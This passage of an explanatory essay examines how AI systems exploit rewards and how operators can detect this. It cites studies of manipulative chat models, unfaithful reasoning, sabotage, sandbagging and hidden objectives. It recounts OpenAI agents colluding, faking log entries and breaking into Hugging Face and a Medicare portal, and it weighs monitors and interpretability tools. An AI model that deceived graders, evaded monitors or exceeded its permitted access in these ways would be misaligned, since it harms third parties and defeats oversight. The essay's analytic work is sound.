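| Good advice for everyone | 6 | 784 | 790 |
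| Encouragement for everyone | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Encouragement only for the 20 | 18 | 784 | 802 |

Targeting scores highest but raises the approval rate only from 79.0% to 80.2%, an increase that an operator could easily mistake for ordinary improvement. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a targeted user.

Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model two users who differed only in their character traits, and it encouraged one and advised the other. This intervention on the input shows that the traits influenced the answer, but not that the model represented the rest of the path, from encouragement to approval. The model could have learned the behaviour as a habit, like the assistant that padded its answers. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, except that no attacker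 planted this one.

### Tests and remedies that missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Training often had no effect on the scores, even when all users had rewarded bad answers. When only 2% had, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests contained nothing like the cue that set off the behaviour.

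An operator who relied on these tests would have found a normal record. A behavioural test using conversations like those in training, with both kinds of user, would have revealed the problem. The company that trained the model could run this test, but an outside evaluator generally could not, because it would not have the training conversations.

The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added ordinary safety examples to the training data. The models then did better on the standard tests, but their harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario hardly decreased, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. An operator who saw the scores improve might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

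They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chat model could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harm, though no version was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chat model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

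The steering assistant does something close to that. The question sounds considerate, and it leads the conversation away from the failure for which the model would have lost approval. Williams and colleagues found that models acting as judges could recognise blatant encouragement of harmful habits but might miss the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice scenarios.

Williams and colleagues also examined the chain of thought of a model trained with users of whom 10% were open to manipulation. When the model encouraged a harmful habit, it almost always justified this in its reasoning as being for the user's own good, though it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. In some examples it cited the user's traits as the reason for treating them differently. This suggests that the model represented part of the relation it was using. But the researchers warn that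 written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they suspect that training had taught this one to rationalise.

The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice scenario is unrealistic. They point to work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

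### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention the shortcuts they use. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions. In five of six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Instead, it sometimes wrote a long justification for the wrong answer.

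Operators who monitored this model only by reading its reasoning would nearly always have missed the shortcut. They could still have found it without looking inside the network, by moving the hint to another answer and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. The model only had to associate a hint with a reward to learn the shortcut, so the experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding a plan.

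Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied reward hacking under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick in the documents was to make a program quit early in a way that the grader counted as success, so the model did not have to discover the link between quitting and passing.

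Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. An operator who tested it only in chats would have believed the problem solved. As in the experiment with swayable users, the remedy improved results on tests that resembled it more than it improved the model's behaviour overall.

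The same kind of training can produce exploits of real-world rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out that a regulation resembles a reward function because it sets measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and often only partly specifies its purpose. For example, a rule that applies to firms with 50 or more employees gives a firm with 60 a reason to split in two.

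Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated environments with rules of this kind and trained language models in them by reinforcement learning. The models learned strategies that complied with the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose, and existing safeguards did little to prevent this. A regulator who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the regulator would have to measure the outcome the rule was meant to secure. The strategies exploit the relation between an action and its legal classification, so they can pass a compliance check even though they are written out in words that everyone can read. No real regulator was involved, so the study doesn't establish how often officials would be fooled.

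### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent had to use one particular weakness to break into a practice system and obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

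The best evidence of what the agents were after comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' chains of thought, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked and that stealing answers was less important. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for answers.

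Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags, so they no longer needed the answers. But they believed that the scorer checked both whether the flag was right and whether the transcript showed that the agent had obtained it through the intended weakness. They called the scorer "causal" because of this second check. They got this idea from a published paper about ExploitGym, and their instructions also said that other methods would fail. They attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding records that would show them how to fool the second check.

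OpenAI had never implemented the second check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents' causal model of the scorer therefore included a check that didn't exist, and they put enormous effort into getting around it.

One submission could have exposed the error, but an agent's run ended when it submitted, so the agent could not report what happened next. Some agents tried to solve this problem by experiment, risking failure on their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. When their virtual machines began restarting unexpectedly, the agents first blamed a memory shortage, then dropped that explanation as others reported restarts without one. This resembles the experimentation Lampinen and colleagues found in much simpler agents.

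This case is the clearest evidence here of a system using a causal model to pursue a score. The agents described the causal model in words, and their actions over several days are hard to explain without it. But the evidence consists only of text and behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They could not, for instance, test whether new agents would simply submit the flag if told that nobody would check their transcripts.

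Inspecting the network before the test would not have found this belief about the scorer either, because the agents formed it from what they read during the test. Training had produced the more general tendency to look for such routes. In a review after the incident, OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI identified some of these tricks only when it investigated the attack, so some exploitation had gone unnoticed in training as well.

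### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report also describes how much its staff had seen beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents in an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads an internal service. Responders discover that agents had taken control of it, and restrict access |
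| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the first of these observations. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by then but did not know whose agents were responsible.

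Most of the time, the activity went unnoticed because nobody was reading the relevant records. OpenAI says that it had concentrated its monitoring of chains of thought on models that its staff used for coding, and much less on research tests. On 27 June, responders did look and understood that agents were using an internal service to communicate, but they misjudged how serious this was. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance.

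OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The claim is plausible because both reports describe the agents as very open about cheating in their reasoning, though outsiders have not confirmed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only a short period around the attack. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, so the public account of what staff missed comes mostly from the company.

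The agents also tried to make the records less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, not human readers, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs. Either way, an operator who relies on logs has to keep them where agents can't alter them.

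### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website by then. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. When it was refused some of the data, it got into an old portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health scheme. It copied internal files and unpublished health statistics, which were totals for groups of people. The government believes the agent saw no personal data.

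The access took place on 18 June UTC (19 June in Australia), according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released in November. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the government 30 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a general address for reports of security flaws.

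The agent apparently used a simple relation, that getting into the portal would provide the data and the data would help it complete its task. Any agent that plans several steps ahead needs some knowledge of this kind. But the published accounts contain no study of the agent's internals, and unlike the Hugging Face transcripts, they don't show its reasoning in detail. It may have worked out the consequences of entering the portal, or it may have learned from earlier tasks to keep trying other routes after a refusal.

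A review of recorded activity was enough to find the break-in, without examining the system's internals. It went unnoticed for those 54 days because, again, nobody had looked. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew about it but did not pass the information on. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted to the inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

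Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had enabled OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about a later case of improper access within 48 hours. Notification took 84 days in the Medicare case. Monitoring can't explain the whole difference, since OpenAI was also under much more pressure to report quickly by then.

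In November, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. Companies will have to report immediately when a model acts outside their control, and allow evaluations of their models. Infobae points out that the announcement doesn't define what counts as acting outside control. A duty to report would have shortened the 30 days but not the 54 days before them, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

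### Would readable internals have made a difference?

Both incidents suggest that OpenAI failed to watch its logs or to act on what it found there, which is a simpler explanation than unreadable causal models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

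This explanation fits the facts well. The agents wrote plainly that they were cheating, and a company that doesn't read such statements is unlikely to study maps of activations. On 27 June, staff had enough information to stop the test but decided not to.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents had become more willing to cheat during training, and better logging would not have changed that. This is a reason to change how models are trained, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to read their internals, since OpenAI traced the increase in cheating by reviewing chains of thought.

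The volume of text is one reason not to conclude that watching logs is enough. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A monitor that only raises alarms would cost less, but it could make the same error.

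The other reason is that the logs' usefulness depended on the agents writing down what they were doing. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents made no effort to disguise theirs. The tasks were also so long and difficult that the agents had to write a lot. Chen and colleagues' model could follow a hint without written reasoning, and it seldom mentioned the hint. If a system could exploit a relation as complicated as the one between transcripts and scores without writing about it, reading its chain of thought would not reveal the exploitation.

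None of these cases shows that exploitation went unnoticed because the model's internals were unreadable, since the record or a different behavioural test could have revealed each one. The booking model that learned to discourage its users comes closest, because each of its questions looks harmless and AI judges had difficulty with them. But an operator could still run the same conversations with a working booking tool and check whether the discouragement stops.

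That record is biased, however, because it contains only exploitation that somebody eventually discovered. Suppose ten systems exploit a relation in ways visible in their logs, and ten others in ways visible only in their internals. If operators catch eight of the first ten and none of the others, all eight known cases will look like failures to watch the logs. The known cases therefore show that poor monitoring is enough for exploitation to go unnoticed, but they can't show how much exploitation good monitoring would still miss.

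## Can inspecting a system's internals reveal exploitation?

If a system exploits a relation without writing about it and behaves normally in every test, operators can find out only by examining its internals. Researchers have found things this way that a model did not write down, including an apparent attempt to mislead a grader. But in most of the successful cases, the researchers had planted the fault themselves or the record also showed the cheating.

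### A camera that a photograph can fool

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem in a general form. Suppose engineers train a network, the predictor, to forecast what a vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then looks for actions that lead to footage in which the vault's diamond is still there. One such plan locks the door, and another lets a thief take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same in both cases, but the predictor has to take the photograph into account to forecast it. Its activations therefore probably contain information about whether the diamond is still there, which the operators need and can't get from the camera.

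The obvious remedy is to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", using training examples answered by people. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into words, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that as its answer.

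Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and that tampering fools the people who label them in 100 cases:

| Training examples | Number | Direct translator agrees with the label | Human simulator agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge correctly | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Tampering fools people | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Training only compares a reporter's answers with the labels, so it favours the human simulator. If the operators discarded every example they had doubts about, both reporters would agree with all the remaining labels, and nothing in the data would favour the direct translator. The two would still differ in the cases for which the operators wanted a reporter.

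One proposed fix is to give the people who write the labels AI assistants that help them investigate each case. They would then detect more kinds of tampering, and a reporter would have to get those cases right to match their labels. This can fail because training can find patterns in data that nobody can find or explain by ordinary investigation, even with assistance. The predictor may then represent a form of tampering that the assisted people miss. A reporter that simulates those people would match every label and be wrong about that form of tampering.

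Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and count a proposal as a failure if they can describe a plausible way for it to go wrong. Their argument therefore doesn't show how often real reporters would simulate people, but it does show that good answers on labelled examples are weak evidence of honesty. For example, the operators of the steering assistant might train a reporter to explain why the assistant asks people to rephrase. The labellers would mostly write "to understand the question", because that is how the request looks, and the reporter could learn to give that answer whatever the real reason.

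### Measurements that agree for the wrong reason

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four text datasets for testing a version of this problem on existing language models. Each example pairs a situation with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them. A detection method is given a model that predicts the measurements accurately and has to tell these two cases apart.

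Inspecting a system's internals may reveal exploitation because the model has to predict the same readings from different causes. If three alarms stay silent, a single fact could explain all three, either that nobody broke in or that a burglar disabled them, and the model's activations may reflect the difference. Some detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the benchmark's datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The benchmark paper recommends that researchers test methods for reading internals without labels on such cases.

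### Searching a model for a planted objective

Blind audits are a more realistic test because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that stand in for human judgement in training.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they were said to reward chocolate in recipes and penalize advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues found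 that it also exploited the other five, which they had held back from this training. This suggests that the model was using a general belief about what causes high scores, rather than just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

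The three successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so the access may not have made the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on those data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the documents. Such a search would be little help in finding a causal relation that a system inferred on its own, because no document would describe it.

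*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether deliberate underperformance could be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and a second team tried to identify those models from their behaviour, their internals or the effects of further training. The second team could not reliably distinguish them from the others. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming.

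### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither labels nor a list of suspected concepts. An NLA consists of two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations h from one layer at one word, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

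E ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training strengthens the ones from which the reconstructor did best. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E ‖h − ĥ‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The fraction is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average, and 1 if it rebuilds everything perfectly. Their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was therefore missing from what the text conveyed, and a relation that matters only rarely could be in that part.

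This design avoids the main cause of the reporter problem, because no person rewards the verbaliser for a believable answer. But reconstruction doesn't require readable text, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both modules on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

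### How faithful the descriptions are

Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning, not in a private code developed by the two modules. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse each time.

The researchers also used the descriptions to try to change what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words, and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the second line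 with "mouse" or "house", though some of the completions were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the formula was removed, it always gave an odd number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference at a single token. This made odd answers much more common, and the increase was larger than after a random change of the same kind.

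This is good evidence that the description captured a link the model was using between its answer and a reward. It is also a small example of a model acting on a causal relation that it doesn't write about. However, the behaviour depended on minor details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. They could also have found the cause without inspecting the internals, by removing the formula from the instructions.

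The descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

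NLAs regularly invent details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about the general theme of a text were right about 64% of the time, but specific claims, such as quotations or numbers, only 24%. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this varies a lot.

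These accuracy figures all concern the content of the input text, which anyone can check. No similar figure exists for claims about a model's reasons. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a likely motive from the topic and present it as something found in the activations. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and test the important ones by other means.

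### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said it was being tested, and it said so in more than 5% of responses in only one of the 16.

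The 5% threshold is low for a method that flags a response if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the method would flag about 5% of responses from those errors alone. The comparison with real use is therefore essential. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

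The researchers also varied how strongly the model should suspect a test. In all six evaluations where they tried it, pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the measured awareness, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic either lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. So the measure follows the model's suspicion at least roughly, but its exact value means little. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced its suspicion, because sampling 50 random points can easily miss a short remark in a long response.

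Operators could use such a measure to decide which test results to distrust. The nearest example of exploitation, rather than recognition alone, comes from an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one of its training tasks forbade macros, but the model used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions did. The Decoder quotes one that describes the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

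If the description is right, the model was using a belief about how a checker would react, and only its internals revealed this. But the program contained both the forbidden macro and the false declaration, so a careful reader would have caught the cheating without an NLA. The internals added a probable motive, which is still useful because an operator who knows the motive can look for other tricks that serve it.

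### Auditing without the training data

The model with the invented Oxford study allowed a stricter test, because the researchers knew the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model with different sets of tools. They trained the NLA on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents, and gave some of the agents no access to the training data.

The Decoder reports that agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% of runs under these conditions, while agents that could only talk to the model or use sparse autoencoders almost never did. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. A report counted as a success only if it showed that the model represented the biases as known flaws, rather than just listing odd habits. Operators would need to find similar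 evidence in a system that exploits a causal relation.

A rate of 12% is low, but operators can repeat an audit. Ten independent runs would have a 72% chance of finding the cause at least once. The operators would then have to work out which one or two of the ten reports were correct. The runs probably aren't independent, though, since a fact that is hard to find once is likely to be hard to find again.

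The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. Output from an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while output from one that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look. The best results came from agents that could search only the early training documents, because a query such as "reward model" led them to the Oxford study almost immediately.

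All this concerns an objective that people planted by training a system on one theme, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A relation that a system learns gradually during ordinary training may be harder to detect.

### Penalising the internal signs of cheating

Operators could use what they read from a model's internals to change its training, instead of waiting for an audit. The interpretability company Goodfire has developed this idea. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used internal features as a reward to make a model invent fewer facts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) applied a similar method to reward hacking.

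Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt said only that the target lay within a certain range. A file contained the exact target, but the instructions forbade the model to open it. A solution found on attempt n earned

0.8 + 0.2/n

so a first-time success earned 1, a success on the second attempt 0.9, and a failure nothing. Opening the file made a first-time success easy.

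The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish forbidden from permitted actions. In each group of 32 attempts at a problem, they took the probe's highest reading in each attempt and measured how many standard deviations it lay above or below the group's average. They multiplied this number by a coefficient of up to 0.4 and subtracted the result from the reward. Suppose half of a group open the file and earn 1, with readings one standard deviation above average, while the other half solve the problem honestly on the second try and earn 0.9, with readings one standard deviation below. With a coefficient of 0.4, the rewards become 0.6 and 1.3, so training now favours the honest attempts.

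| Training on the number puzzles | Opens the file (puzzles) | Solves honestly (puzzles) | Opens the file (chess) | Solves honestly (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| With penalties based on internals | Near zero | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

The chess columns come from a similar test that the models had not been trained on, in which a file of best moves was forbidden. Before any of this training, the model opened that file in 30% of games and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. The penalty therefore seems to have discouraged something more general than opening one particular file. A version of the detector trained only on honest and dishonest solutions to programming tasks also worked.

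Still, opening a file is an action that every log records. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a similar case, in which a probe detected cheating almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a simple check of the output. Fel and colleagues compared their method with one that used the log to discard every attempt in which the model opened the file. The log-based method prevented cheating in only one of three runs, but discarding an attempt is milder than penalising it. A fairer baseline would subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the log showed that the model had opened the file, and their baselines don't include this.

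The researchers had also built another flaw into the number puzzles. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also earn full marks by learning this pattern. Some of the 96–98% "honest" solutions may have relied on it. The penalty removed the shortcut that the probe could recognise but had no effect on this one, which nobody had trained the probe to detect.

Fel and colleagues' work on flattery makes a better case for inspecting internals. They studied a stage of training in which language models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. After this stage, the models gave in more often when a user disputed a correct answer. Yet almost nothing in the training data looked objectionable. A language model that examined the pairs judged fewer than 1% to contain flattery, and removing suspicious pairs hardly helped.

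The researchers instead penalised the model's reliance on flattery. Let z be the activations, v the direction in them that represents flattery, and s how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. The most successful version penalised the square of

(slope of s along v) × (amount of v in z)

The first factor measures how much the preference would change if the activations moved towards flattery, and the second measures how much flattery the activations already represent. Their product therefore estimates how much flattery contributes to the preference. In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the penalty prevented an increase in flattery and preserved nearly all the other benefits of the training. The penalty resembles the path-specific objectives that remove the gain from flattering users, except that it cuts a path inside the network.

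Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but this is uncertain. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough, though its usefulness will depend partly on how much human work it takes to identify the right patterns.

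*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple penalties gave only limited protection, which supports a general worry that training against a detector may weaken it. In Goodfire's number puzzles, a new probe fitted after training could still recognise forbidden actions with 97% to 98% accuracy. But fitting such a probe requires labelled examples of the cheating, which operators have only for kinds of cheating they already know about.

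### Causes that nobody has named

Operators can sometimes find an unintended path with only a vague idea of what to look for. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In its training data, every patient with a collapsed lung, and only those patients, had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so the classifier could learn to look for the tube. On the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 56% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

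The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that best separated the two groups, and asked a language model which of them were not evidence of the disease. It picked out tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Penalising reliance on these features raised accuracy on the worst group to at least the level of balanced training. Each test group contained only 25 patients, so small differences mean little. It also helped that tubes are already a medical concept, which let the language model recognise them as irrelevant.

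Operators can use anomaly detection without first identifying a particular concept in the system's internals. They record activations from cases in which they trust that a good score has the intended cause. Later, they investigate any good score whose activations look unlike those from any trusted case. In the vault example, the forecast of a visible diamond would usually come from a representation of the diamond. If it came from a representation of a photograph instead, the activations should look different, and operators could notice this without having thought of photographs beforehand.

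Inspection is difficult because most unusual cases are harmless. Suppose an assistant exploits its users in 10 of 10,000 conversations, and a detector flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 conversations, of which 9 involve exploitation. The operators would also have to examine the other 100, possibly without knowing what triggered the detector.

The trusted cases also have to be free of exploitation. If the steering assistant was already asking people to rephrase hard questions when the operators collected their examples, its steering would count as normal. So would a habit like padding, which soon appears in every answer. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to catching rare exploitation than exploitation that happens all the time.

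Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the person who trains a model can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect. For some kinds of model, this is true even if the inspector has full access to the weights.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Inspecting a system's internals would matter less if its chain of thought remained "monitorable", meaning that someone reading it could reliably tell what the system was doing. The Decoder describes signs of trouble in the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The models' reasoning used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" unusually often, in senses that were hard to interpret. In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test but submitted only five, deliberately changing two of those to wrong answers. The reasoning still showed that the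 model had known the correct answers.

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its newest model's chain of thought is harder to monitor, which weakens the method that exposed the Hugging Face agents' plans. NLAs can't easily replace it because they generate about 500 tokens for every token they examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long, and describing one million tokens in full would take 500 million. Operators can run a probe on every token with little compute, but it detects only the concept they trained it to detect.
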